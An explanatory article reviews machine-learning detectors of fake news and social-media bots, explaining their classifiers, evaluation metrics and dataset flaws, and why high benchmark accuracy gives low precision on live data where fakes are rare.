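# Detecting Fake News and Bot Accounts with Machine Learning: Reported Accuracies and Performance on Live Data

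## What are these systems asked to detect, and how do they work?

A fake-news detector takes a story, or the record of how it spread, and estimates whether the story is false or misleading. A bot detector takes a social-media account and estimates whether software runs it. Nearly all of these programs are machine-learning classifiers. Researchers collect labeled examples, and an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs match the labels as closely as possible, so nobody writes rules for telling the classes apart.

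The main reason to automate detection is that users of the large platforms publish hundreds of thousands of posts a minute, far more than moderators and fact-checkers can read. Academic interest rose sharply after the 2016 US presidential election, with its false stories and Russian-run accounts. Much of the research concerns Twitter (now X), probably because its data used to be easy to get.

### What gets classified

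Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, a review of 248 papers on automated misinformation detection, sorted the field by the smallest thing that each method tries to label. They found five such units:

- a claim, which is a single statement with at least a subject, a predicate and an object
- an article, meaning news-like writing of 100 words or more
- an account, with its profile and everything it has posted
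- a network, meaning a set of accounts and the interactions among them
- a website, including its text, its images and the servers that host it

The choice of unit matters because researchers often apply a label made for one unit to another. For example, they may grade a few hundred websites and count every article on a bad site as fake, because checking the articles one by one is slow.

"Fake news" usually means news-like articles or claims that somebody has judged false or misleading. Many papers use "misinformation" for the same target. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) uses "false news" instead, because politicians had begun applying "fake news" to any outlet that did not support them.

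Definitions of "bot" vary. *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) counts any account "controlled in part by software". *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) counts only accounts that software controls exclusively or predominantly. A person who writes some posts and schedules the rest with a script could be a bot under the first definition but not the second. *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2017) recommends using "social bot" for a bot that also imitates a person, whether for good or bad ends.

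### Falsehood, automation and fraud are different things

Falsehood, automation and fraud overlap, but none of them implies another. Falsehood concerns what an account posts, automation concerns how somebody operates it, and fraud depends on what the operator is trying to get out of other people.

Plenty of bots are harmless and open about what they are. Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, collected 3,389 accounts that users of the discussion site Reddit had recognised as bots, and grouped them into 18 types, several of which do moderation or utility work. Reddit's own AutoModerator, which helps to enforce the rules of individual forums, has commented more than 600 million times. (Their method undercounts covert bots, as they acknowledge, so the sample says little about how common the malicious kind is.)

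Bots also spread true news. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral traced about 126,000 cascades on Twitter, where a cascade is a tweet and its unbroken chain of retweets. They found that bots sped up the spread of true and false stories at the same rate, and concluded that false stories spread further because of people.

People can spread fake news on a large scale by hand. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered US voters through the 2020 election and found that 2,107 of them posted 80% of the panel's links to fake-news sites. At most 7.1% of that group could count as bots, and most of the group's output seems to have come from persistent manual retweeting. However, a panel built from voter records will contain few fully automated accounts. In a sample that did not start from voters, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018),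 in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, labelled 6% of the accounts sharing low-credibility articles as bots, and those accounts posted 31% of the tweets linking to such articles. A bot detector assigned the labels, so both percentages depend on its accuracy.

Fraud overlaps with both fake news and bot activity but is not the same as either. In Ferrara's taxonomy, people, programs or both may run a spam account. Sellers of fake followers supply accounts that post almost nothing, true or false. Thieves take over accounts with a genuine history that real people opened years earlier. Even a perfect bot detector would therefore miss some fraud, and it would not identify fake news.

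### A text classifier

The most common way to detect fake news is to look at the words. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) describes a typical system in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

Verma started with a benchmark dataset, a fixed, labelled collection that many research groups use to train and compare classifiers. It contains 21,417 genuine articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. After removing duplicates and very short texts, Verma had 38,826 articles and used a random split to assign 70% to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing. The algorithm fits its parameters to the training part, the researcher uses the validation part to choose among competing models, and the published score comes from the test part.

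The program then turns each article into numbers. It strips out everything except letters, and counts single words and two-word phrases, keeping the 50,000 most frequent terms. A raw count would give too much importance to words that appear everywhere, so it weights each count by a formula known as TF-IDF (term frequency, inverse document frequency):

weight = (1 + ln *tf*) × (1 + ln((1 + *N*) / (1 + *df*)))

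Here *tf* is the number of times the term occurs in the article, *N* is the number of training articles and *df* is the number of those articles that contain the term. With Verma's 27,177 training articles, a word that occurs three times in an article gets a weight of about 13.8 if only 100 training articles contain it, and about 3.6 if half of them do. A last step rescales the weights so that long articles do not count more than short ones.

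A linear model such as logistic regression turns these weights into a score. It has one coefficient per term, positive if the term is more common in fake articles and negative if it is more common in genuine ones. The program multiplies each weight by its coefficient, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total, *z*, to a score between 0 and 1 with the function 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). Training finds the coefficients that bring these scores closest to the labels, with a penalty on large coefficients. Someone must also choose a threshold, usually 0.5 by default, above which the program flags an article.

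The more modern version replaces the word counts with a language model, usually starting from BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its developers first trained it on large amounts of unlabelled text to fill in hidden words and to tell whether one sentence followed another. A researcher can then fine-tune it, as *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) describes, by adding a small output layer with two outcomes, fake and not fake, and continuing the training on labelled articles. Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version with about 66 million adjustable numbers, with two passes through the training articles. Unlike a word count, such a model takes account of word order and context. But it learns from the same labels, and it scores an article without using any outside source.

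### An account classifier

Bot detectors usually work from an account's profile and a record of its activity. Botometer, the best-known public bot detector for Twitter, computed more than 1,000 features per account and needed the account's 200 most recent tweets. Twitter's restrictions on data requests limited it to 43,200 accounts a day. A smaller system by Yang and colleagues used only the profile information attached to every tweet and could look up 8.6 million accounts a day.

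They computed 20 features from each profile. Some are counts, such as followers, accounts followed, tweets and likes. Others are those counts divided by the account's age in hours, which gives the rate at which it tweets or gains followers. One feature measures how much the account's handle resembles ordinary handles. The researchers collected over two million handles, calculated how often each possible pair of adjacent characters occurred, and used those frequencies to score every handle. A random string, such as a script might generate, is scored as improbable.

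The features go into a random forest, a collection of decision trees (100 in this case). Each tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the account follows more than a certain number of others, and then classifies the account as bot or human. The training algorithm grows each tree from a different random sample of the labelled accounts, so the trees make different mistakes. The bot score is the share of trees that classify the account as a bot, so if 73 of the 100 do, the score is 0.73. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020) describes this scoring method for an earlier version of Botometer.

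Yang and colleagues' model gave accounts a more bot-like score if they had long handles or were rapidly following more accounts, and a more human-like score if they had a verified badge, many followers or many likes. This fits the intuition that bots follow many accounts but attract few followers.

Researchers obtained the labels in different ways. Some set up decoy accounts to attract spammers or bought fake followers from vendors. Others collected accounts that identified themselves as bots, and several teams inspected accounts and labelled them by hand. In one of the hand-labelled sets, the annotators agreed with each other only 75% of the time.

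The default threshold of 0.5 is not always the best one for separating bots from humans. Yang and colleagues found that the threshold that best balanced catching bots with avoiding false alarms on humans was 0.48 on data like the training data, but 0.32 on datasets the model had not seen.

### A graph method

Text and account classifiers treat each item separately. A graph method also uses the connections between items. Here, a graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges).

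Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *BotRGCN*, make every Twitter account a node and draw two kinds of edge, one for "following" and one for "follower". Each account begins with a list of numbers, or vector, that encodes its self-description, its tweets and its profile settings. The program then updates all the vectors at once:

new vector = *A* × (own vector) + *B* × (average vector of the accounts it follows) + *C* × (average vector of its followers)

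Training determines the numbers in tables *A*, *B* and *C*. After one round, each account's vector contains information about its neighbours. After two rounds, which worked well in the reported tests, it also contains information about the neighbours' neighbours. A final layer converts the vector into a probability that the account is a bot. The aim is to catch bots that look ordinary individually but can be identified by the accounts they are connected to.

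The same idea works for news. *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning* (Monti, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) represents the spread of a single story as a graph. Each tweet or retweet that carries the story's link is a node. An edge joins two nodes if one author follows the other or if the story passed from one to the other. The researchers had to infer who got the story from whom. They assumed that a retweeter got it from the most recent earlier tweeter in the cascade whom they follow or, if they follow none, from the earlier tweeter with the most followers. The model mixes each node's information with that of its neighbours twice, averages over the whole graph, and outputs a probability that the story is fake.

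Monti and colleagues labelled their data more carefully than most. They started from professional fact-checkers' verdicts on individual claims and hired annotators to read the web pages connected with each claim. A page that repeated a false claim got the label "false", and one that denied it got the label "true".

Such a method might work because false stories tend to spread differently from true ones. Vosoughi and colleagues reported that true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

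### Proxies for truth

None of the systems above checks whether anything is true. Cai (2026), in *Spectral Analysis of Fake News Propagation*, separates knowledge-based methods, which compare a claim with external facts, from methods that rely on style, source or pattern of spread. Only the knowledge-based methods, which include recent systems where a language model looks up evidence, address truth directly. The rest detect what Xiao and Mayer call a proxy target, a signal that tends to accompany falsehood but doesn't establish it. Every article-level method in their review detected a proxy target.

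Style, source and spread are easier to use than fact-checking because they are already in the data. Verifying every statement in a full-length article is hard even for a person, and during a breaking event there may be no reference to check the statements against.

The training procedure also favours learning a publisher's style over learning to tell whether an article is true. Verma describes an article as having two parts, the content that bears on whether it is true and the marks left by its publisher's habits. If all the genuine articles come from one publisher and all the fake ones from others, both parts predict the label. An algorithm that only minimises errors will then use the publisher's style, because it is much easier to extract than the content that bears on truth.

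A proxy may still be useful, for instance to decide what a human fact-checker should read first, as long as it remains associated with whether stories are true. But it fails in predictable cases. Reliable outlets make mistakes and unreliable ones often report real events, so a source's reputation does not establish whether a particular story is true. Spread patterns cannot be used to assess a story before it has begun to spread.

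Bot detectors have a version of the same problem. Whether software runs an account is a matter of fact, but outsiders cannot see it, so detectors rely on indirect signals. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) lists the traditional ones as high posting rates, very regular activity and odd patterns of connection, though some people also post at high rates. Xiao and Mayer found that definitions of "trolls", accounts that set out to disrupt or deceive, are close to circular because they define a troll as an account that behaves like known trolls.

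### How researchers score a detector

Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 articles, of which 200 are fake, and that a detector produces these results:

| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Genuine | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The standard measures all follow from the four inner cells, except the last one below:

- Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector got right: (180 + 740) / 1,000 = 92%.
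- Precision is the share of flagged items that were rightly flagged: 180 / 240 = 75%.
- Recall is the share of fake items that the detector flagged: 180 / 200 = 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flagged: 60 / 800 = 7.5%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82. The harmonic mean stays low if either of the two is low.
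- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes: (90% + 92.5%) / 2 = 91.25%.
- ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A detector that flagged nothing would reach 80% accuracy on this test, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, which is chance, and its recall would be zero.

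Calculating ROC-AUC requires the underlying scores, because it doesn't depend on a single threshold. The 200 fake and 800 genuine articles form 160,000 pairs of one fake and one genuine article. The detector must have scored the fake article higher in the 133,200 pairs where it flagged only the fake one, and lower in the 1,200 where it flagged only the genuine one. The order in the other 25,600 pairs can't be determined from the table, so the ROC-AUC could be anything from about 0.83 to 0.99.

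Every other measure changes with the threshold. If the operator raises it, the detector flags fewer genuine articles but misses more fake ones. Precision, F1 and accuracy also depend on prevalence, the share of items that are fake, which is assumed to be 20% in this example.

Under a random split, the training and test articles come from the same collection, so they share the same publishers, events and proportion of fakes. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it classifies in use. A test score predicts performance in use only to the extent that these two sets of data are alike.

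## What accuracies have been published?

Published accuracies for fake-news detectors range from under 25% to almost 100%. Pittman (2025) collected 153 of them in *Truth in Text*, from 40 studies that used 37 datasets. The median was 82%, and 45 of the 153 exceeded 90%. These figures probably overstate the field's typical accuracy, because good results are easier to publish than bad ones. Pittman acknowledges this bias but does not correct for it.

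The type of method explained very little of the spread in accuracy. Support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, scored from 25.5% to 99.9%, and the differences between 12 categories of method were not statistically significant (p = 0.997). This suggests that much of the spread comes from the datasets. It does not show that all methods are equally good, because the studies tested them on different data.

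### Scores on well-known datasets

The table below shows eleven results, with the size and make-up of the data behind each. Four come from *TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022), which re-implemented 35 bot detectors and ran them on nine datasets. For each dataset shown, the table gives the most accurate detector. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied bots that use large language models to write their posts. For fake news, *DRES* (2025) chooses a combination of classifiers for each item, and *Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection* (Kuntur, Krzywda and colleagues, 2026) linked articles with similar wording into a graph. The results for PHEME, a collection of Twitter rumours, and for fake accounts on the Spanish social network Tuenti come from a list by Xiao and Mayer, which omits sizes and class balances.

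| Task | Dataset | Size | Class balance | Method | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake articles | ISOT | 44,898 articles (38,826 after cleaning) | 52% fake before cleaning | DistilBERT | F1 0.999 | Verma, 2026 |
| Fake articles | FakeNewsNet | about 23,900 | uneven | graph network | F1 0.791 | Kuntur and colleagues, 2026 |
| Political claims | LIAR | about 12,800 | six uneven classes | combination of classifiers | F1 0.385 | *DRES*, 2025 |
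| Rumours | PHEME | – | – | sentiment of the text | accuracy 86% | Ajao and colleagues, 2019, in Xiao and Mayer |
| Bots | cresci-2017 | 14,368 accounts | 76% bots | profile and text features | accuracy 98.8% | Feng and colleagues, 2022 |
| Bots | midterm-18 | 50,538 accounts | 84% bots | BotHunter (profile features) | accuracy 99.3% | Feng and colleagues, 2022 |
| Bots | TwiBot-20 | 11,826 labelled accounts | 56% bots | graph network | accuracy 86.9% | Feng and colleagues, 2022 |
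| Bots | TwiBot-22 | 1,000,000 accounts | 14% bots | BotRGCN (graph network) | accuracy 79.7% | Feng and colleagues, 2022 |
| Language-model bots | Fox8-23 | 2,280 accounts | 50% bots | TRACE-Bot | accuracy 98.5% | Wang and colleagues, 2026 |
| Language-model bots | BotSim-24 | 2,906 accounts | 66% bots | TRACE-Bot | accuracy 97.5% | Wang and colleagues, 2026 |
| Fake accounts | Tuenti | – | – | graph clustering | true positives over 90% | Cao and colleagues, 2012, in Xiao and Mayer |

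The same method can look mediocre or very good depending on which measure is quoted. BotRGCN's accuracy on TwiBot-22 was 79.7%, but its F1 was only 0.575. *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (2025) reports 0.896 for BotRGCN on the same dataset, apparently as a ROC-AUC.

Class balance matters too. A program that called every account in midterm-18 a bot would already be right 84% of the time. In TwiBot-22 as a whole, 86% of the accounts are human. (The test part probably held more bots than that, because some methods that found very few bots scored about 71%. With the full dataset's balance they would have scored about 86%.)

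FakeNewsNet has the same problem. It combines celebrity stories from the fact-checking site GossipCop with political stories from PolitiFact, and *Bridging Thoughts and Words* (2025) reports results for each separately. A BERT classifier was 84% accurate on the celebrity stories, but its F1 score on the fake ones was 0.68. It was 61% accurate on the political stories.

### Why the dataset matters so much

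The same method, *DRES*, scored 0.385 on LIAR and 0.973 on a COVID-19 dataset, so this difference must come from the data.

LIAR consists of short statements that PolitiFact graded on six levels, from "pants on fire" to "true". A classifier has to tell "barely true" from "half true", and random guessing would be right about one time in six. Merging the grades into two makes the task much easier, and it isn't always obvious when researchers have done this. Kuntur and colleagues describe LIAR as a six-class task and report an F1 of 0.592, far above the score in *DRES*, but their Matthews correlation (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was only 0.19. A six-class classifier with that F1 would normally have a correlation near 0.5, and a two-class one near 0.2, so they may well have merged the grades.

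Many statements in LIAR also lack the context needed to judge them. For *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024), eight experts examined 1,230 claims from 29 datasets. The paper gives the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator. The experts found at least half of the claims impossible to judge from the text alone. In most of the datasets, including LIAR, more than a quarter of the claims remained impossible to judge even with a web search, so a high score on such data would be suspicious.

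Other datasets are easy to classify for reasons unrelated to truth. Thibault and colleagues trained a classifier on only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset and flagged 12 datasets in which those words predicted the labels unrealistically well. The 12 include ISOT, whose genuine articles all come from one news agency, and TruthSeeker2023, a set of tweets in which nearly all those mentioning a politician other than Donald Trump are labeled "false".

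In two rumour datasets, Twitter15 and Twitter16, the time a tweet was posted helps predict its label. A classifier given only each tweet's approximate posting time reached an F1 above 0.8, while GPT-4, without any training on the labelled examples, scored between 0.49 and 0.67. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (2022) attributes such patterns to how researchers collected the posts. They searched for keywords from events that a fact-checking site had covered, which tied particular events to particular labels. The searches also returned many duplicate posts, so a random split puts copies of the same post in both the training and test sets.

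Bot datasets differ in similar ways. According to Feng and colleagues, most contain only a few kinds of bot and genuine user. They built TwiBot-22 by starting from a single account and following its connections, deliberately picking accounts that differed from one another. This variety is probably one reason for the lower scores. BotSim-24, by contrast, comes from a simulated environment. Wang and colleagues got 99.0% accuracy on it from profile information alone, and 97.5% after adding tweets and behaviour.

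Errors in the labels also limit the scores. Experts labelled 1,000 of the accounts in TwiBot-22, and a combination of hand-written rules and trained programs labelled the rest. When checked against some of the experts' labels, this combination was right 90.5% of the time, so even a perfect detector could lose about ten points. The labelling programs included three types of graph network (GCN, GAT and R-GCN). The three most accurate detectors on TwiBot-22 are of these same types, so their lead may come partly from making the same mistakes as the labelling programs.

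*A Systematic Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of Studies on Online Fake News* found a strong negative correlation between sample size and accuracy, perhaps because larger datasets are more varied. Size alone does not make a dataset hard to classify, however, as the 99.3% score on the large midterm-18 dataset shows.

Scores for similar methods on the same dataset can differ widely. Kuntur and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.679 for logistic regression on ISOT, while Verma's linear model reached 0.981 there after the removal of obvious giveaways. Kuntur and colleagues' average has a standard deviation of about 0.30, so some runs probably failed outright. This makes it hard to trust their graph networks' lead of almost 30 points over logistic regression.

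Inconsistent dataset names add to the confusion. Kuntur and colleagues list their ISOT results under "Kaggle", after the website that hosts a copy. *Dac-Fake* (2025) calls the same 44,898 articles the "Reuter" dataset and uses "Kaggle" for a different collection of 20,800.

### A review of 248 papers

Few researchers who report such scores have tested their detectors under conditions close to real use. The best evidence for this is Xiao and Mayer's review, which appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025.

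They started from 23 highly cited surveys and the papers listed in them. They then searched Google Scholar for work on misinformation detection and automated fact-checking, keeping the most cited results and sampling by year so that older papers would not dominate. This left 219 relevant papers. A separate search of four leading security conferences added 29 more, mostly about accounts and networks. The papers date from 2009 to 2024.

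One reader went through all the papers three times, noting what each method was supposed to detect, what it actually detected and how it was evaluated. As a check, two people independently coded 30 randomly chosen papers. They agreed strongly, with a Fleiss' kappa above 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The review also describes the datasets, features and models in detail for 87 of the papers.

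About 70% of the papers that report performance claim more than 80% accuracy on at least one task, a generous count because it uses each paper's best task. Fewer than 10% of all the methods were tested on data from around the time of the study, and fewer than 5% were tested in real time.

The few real-time tests mostly went badly. Two teams that classified whole websites got much worse results than in their experiments. Xiao and Mayer think the most likely reason is that most websites carry no news, unlike those in the training data.

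Other researchers can seldom check the published numbers. Xiao and Mayer looked for the code and data behind 50 papers and found a complete method or dataset for 14 of them. They wrote to 27 authors, of whom nine replied and six supplied at least part of what was missing. Fewer than 30% of their attempts to obtain both code and data succeeded. Checking became harder when Twitter shut off its data service, because 36 of the 50 papers relied on tweets. Xiao and Mayer reran three published methods but could test only one of them on new material, where it did no better than chance.

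### How the studied tasks differ from a platform's

In many studies, people do much of the difficult work of selecting and sorting texts before the classifier starts. In 42% of the papers on news articles, researchers picked one or more stories, such as the 2016 election or the Boston Marathon bombing, and trained and tested on different texts about the same stories. When a story breaks, a platform has no labelled examples and has to find the relevant posts among everything else people are writing. Some methods that supposedly use only patterns of spread, not content, also relied on posts that somebody had already sorted by rumour.

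Detectors of troll accounts depend on lists of known trolls, which investigators compiled largely by hand, sometimes with information that outsiders can't get. A classifier then looks for similar accounts, and all the studies that worked this way report accuracies above 80%. But a platform also needs to find operations whose accounts don't resemble any on the list, and some of the researchers admit that their methods can't do this.

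Most article classifiers label a whole text true or false, although only a sentence or two may be wrong. No classifier in the 248 papers was designed to detect insinuation or leading questions, which can mislead readers without stating anything false.

Platforms rely heavily on user reports and human moderators. They also use automation, often to extend a decision a person has already made, for example by finding more posts like one a moderator has flagged. Xiao and Mayer suggest that researchers work more on combining automation with human moderation, including programs that decide which cases moderators should see first.

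The review covers only English text, and because it selected papers by citations, it favours influential papers over typical ones. It stops in 2024, so it can't show whether evaluation has improved since. Wang and colleagues still used a random split in 2026, but one paper is weak evidence about the field. The largest gap is detectors built on large language models, which Xiao and Mayer discuss only briefly in a supplement, so their percentages mostly describe an older generation of classifiers.

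## Why can a highly accurate detector be wrong about most of what it flags?

Genuine items usually far outnumber fake ones on a live platform, so even a detector that wrongly flags only a small share of genuine items can produce more false alarms than correct flags. This problem is hard to see in benchmark results because fake items often make up half of the dataset.

### From prevalence to precision

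Call the prevalence *p*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*. A share *p* of the stream is fake and the detector catches *r* of it, so correct flags amount to *pr* of the whole stream. The other 1 − *p* is genuine, and the detector wrongly flags *f* of that. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Take a detector that catches 95% of fake items and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. Given 100,000 items, it would produce these results:

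| Prevalence | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 5% | 4,750 | 4,750 | 50% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | about 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | about 2% |

The detector is the same in every row. Its ratio of correct flags to false alarms is the ratio of fake to genuine items times *r*/*f*, which is 19 here. At 5% prevalence there are 19 genuine items for each fake one, so the detector produces as many false alarms as correct flags. Ignoring prevalence is called the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel.

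The formula also works backwards. To reach a precision *q*, the detector needs a false-positive rate of

*f* = *pr*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *p*))

A detector with recall still at 95% would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 9,500 to reach 90% precision at 0.1% prevalence. This is some 470 times lower than the 5% in the example. Most benchmarks are too small to measure such a rate. Verma's test set held fewer than 8,000 articles, so a classifier could get every one right and still have a false-positive rate above 1 in 9,500.

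When fakes are rare, each tenfold drop in their prevalence requires a roughly tenfold cut in the false-positive rate to keep precision (the share of flagged items that are fake) about the same. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% if attacks make up 1% of interactions, but 8.3% if they make up 0.1%. In the second case, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to 47.4%.

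All of this assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same on live data as in the test, which is often too optimistic.

### What accuracy and ROC-AUC leave out

The detector in the table has an accuracy of 95% in every row because it correctly classifies 95% of the fake items and 95% of the genuine ones. At 0.1% prevalence, a program that flags nothing would be more accurate, at 99.9%.

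ROC-AUC doesn't change with prevalence either, because it compares fake and genuine items one pair at a time. It also summarizes performance over all thresholds, most of which would be useless for a rare target. The thresholds with a false-positive rate below 1 in 1,000 contribute at most 0.001 to the score, yet these may be the only ones an operator could use.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives an example from AI-generated image detection. If 1% of images were fake, a combination of several detectors would have a precision of 13%, compared with 57% for a single detector. This reversed the paper's earlier ranking of the two. The combination's false-positive rate was 9.4 times the single detector's, while the published figures imply it caught only about 6% more of the fakes.

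### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the threshold lowers recall by an amount that depends on how the scores of fake and genuine items overlap. Suppose the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width. A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate then has an ROC-AUC of 0.99, which most papers would present as excellent. If 0.1% of all items are fake and the operator raises the threshold until 90% of flagged items are fake, recall falls to about 22%.

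In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) measured how prevalence affects precision in detecting phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords and other data. They built 975 test sets in which phishing made up between 0.05% and 5% of the pages, and compared them with a larger set at 24%. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the phishing pages, their best model had a precision of 97% at 24% prevalence, 54% at 1% and 9% at 0.05%. Stricter thresholds gave much higher precision. Averaged over all levels of recall, the same model's precision at 0.05% prevalence was about 60%, so it could still be useful to someone willing to miss many of the phishing pages. Dalton and colleagues attribute most of the strong results published on phishing detection to unrealistically high prevalence in the test data.

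### A live test on 1.3 million websites

Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, built a classifier for whole websites and ran it on a live feed. They counted a site as disinformation if it looked like a news outlet but seriously departed from the norms of professional journalism. Their definition included satire that readers could easily mistake for news.

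The classifier was a random forest that used 33 features of a site's domain name, security certificate and hosting, but not the content of its articles. These included whether the domain name contained a word like "herald", which company had registered it, and how many other domains shared the site's certificate. Many of these features exist before a site publishes anything, so a detector could in principle flag the site early.

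The labelled data contained 551 disinformation sites, 553 genuine news sites and 555 sites without news (the "other" class). The researchers knew that sites without news would dominate any live feed, but they balanced the classes because a model trained mostly on such sites could minimise its errors by classifying every site as "other".

On these data, the ROC-AUC for disinformation sites was 0.95 and the precision-recall AUC was 0.93. The precision-recall AUC is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Unlike ROC-AUC, it depends on prevalence. A third of the sites in this collection were disinformation, and the score would be lower if that share were smaller.

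The team then ran the system for five days on newly registered domains, new security certificates and links from Twitter and Reddit, and it classified 1,326,151 websites. The researchers sampled 300 sites that had appeared on Twitter, 100 from each predicted class, and labelled them by hand. Of the 100 sites flagged as disinformation, five were flagged correctly, a precision of 0.05. With a sample this small, the true precision could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

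They suggested three possible causes:

- Most websites have nothing to do with news, and most news links on social media lead to genuine outlets. False alarms can therefore outnumber correct flags even if the classifier is good.
- The training data may have become outdated as the features of disinformation sites changed.
- The classifier may have learned an accident of the dataset. All the genuine news sites were still online, but only about 34% of the disinformation sites were, and the team had reconstructed the features of the rest from archives. Part of what it learned may have been how to recognise a dead website.

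The rarity of disinformation alone could explain the low precision. The detector in the table above would also have a precision of 5% if about one in 360 sites were disinformation. But the paper reports neither the prevalence of disinformation nor the false-positive rate on the live feed, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed.

Hounsel and colleagues still considered a precision of 0.05 good enough to be plausibly useful. They could discard false alarms quickly, and the short trial found two disinformation sites that nobody had publicly reported. A reviewer would find one disinformation site per 20 flags, compared with one per 360 sites checked at random if disinformation were that rare. This is a reasonable defence of a tool that suggests sites for a person to check, but it would not justify automatic blocking, which would block 19 innocent sites for every disinformation site.

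### Two other live tests

Chen and Freire (2020) ran a similar test at about the same time, in *Proactive Discovery of Fake News Domains from Real-Time Social Media Feeds*. This test and the previous one are the real-time website tests in Xiao and Mayer's review. Chen and Freire's classifier judged pages by layout and writing style. It had an ROC-AUC of 0.97 on about 14,000 labelled pages, half of them from fake-news sites.

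For the live test, they collected 24 hours of tweets about the impeachment of Donald Trump in October 2019, added earlier tweets by the same users, and extracted 4,042 website domains. They took their labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets, and counted a rating of "mixed" or worse as fake. Raising the threshold had the expected effect:

| Threshold | Precision (lower bound) | Recall among rated domains |
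|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Keeping only domains that overlapping groups of users had shared raised precision at the strictest threshold to 0.29, but recall fell to 0.19.

The precision figures are lower bounds because Chen and Freire counted every flagged domain without a rating as an error. With their preferred settings, 76% of the rated domains they flagged were "mixed" or worse, although more than half of those were only "mixed". They also checked the 20 highest-scoring unrated domains by hand and judged six to be fake and six mixed. The true precision was therefore probably well above the figures in the table, but we can't tell from this test how far above.

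Pereira, Greene and colleagues (2023) reported better results from a later test in *Navigating the Web of Misinformation*. Their classifier used anonymised traffic from Microsoft's Edge browser, which showed where a site's visitors came from and where they went next. The most informative features were traffic to and from known misinformation sites. Their best models had a precision of 0.98 to 0.99 on labelled data, but precision averaged 0.71 on randomly sampled domains with at least 3,000 visits a month.

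In October, for example, the classifier flagged 77 of 32,292 sampled domains, and experts confirmed 54 of them as misinformation. The 23 false alarms imply a false-positive rate of only about 1 in 1,400. Yet three in ten flags were wrong, because the confirmed misinformation sites made up just 0.17% of the sample. (Any that the classifier missed would add to this. Pereira and colleagues put recall at 0.72, but they checked only 200 unflagged domains for each way of choosing candidates, which is far too few to find something this rare.)

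Precision also depended on which domains they fed to the classifier. It was 0.78 for domains that exchanged traffic directly with a known misinformation site. When they added domains one step further removed, the pool grew from about 32,000 domains to about 1.3 million and precision fell to 0.47. Their figures imply that confirmed misinformation sites fell from about 2.3% of the pool to 0.07%. Narrowing the pool raises prevalence, but it leaves out misinformation sites that don't exchange traffic with known ones. If run on all 350 million registered domains, the classifier would flag about 800,000, too many for people to check.

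The paper presents its precision of 0.78 as more than ten times better than the 0.05 of Hounsel and colleagues. Some of that improvement probably comes from testing established sites with regular visitors and choosing ones close to known misinformation, so the two figures aren't a direct comparison of the methods.

### How common are fake news and fake accounts?

Estimates of how common fake news is vary widely. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain during October 2025. Professional fact-checkers judged whether each sampled post contained a false or misleading claim that could cause public harm. They put the prevalence at about 1% on LinkedIn, 8% on Instagram, 11% on X, 12% on YouTube, 15% on Facebook and 25% on TikTok.

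These figures approximate what users see when they read about five topics with a high risk of misinformation, including health and the war in Ukraine. The researchers searched for keywords on these topics. Half of the keywords were terms that often or mostly appear in misleading posts, such as "climate scam". The researchers sampled posts in proportion to views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be chosen as one with 10,000. They excluded irrelevant posts, such as those about sport and entertainment. The prevalence would probably be much lower for a detector that scans every new post.

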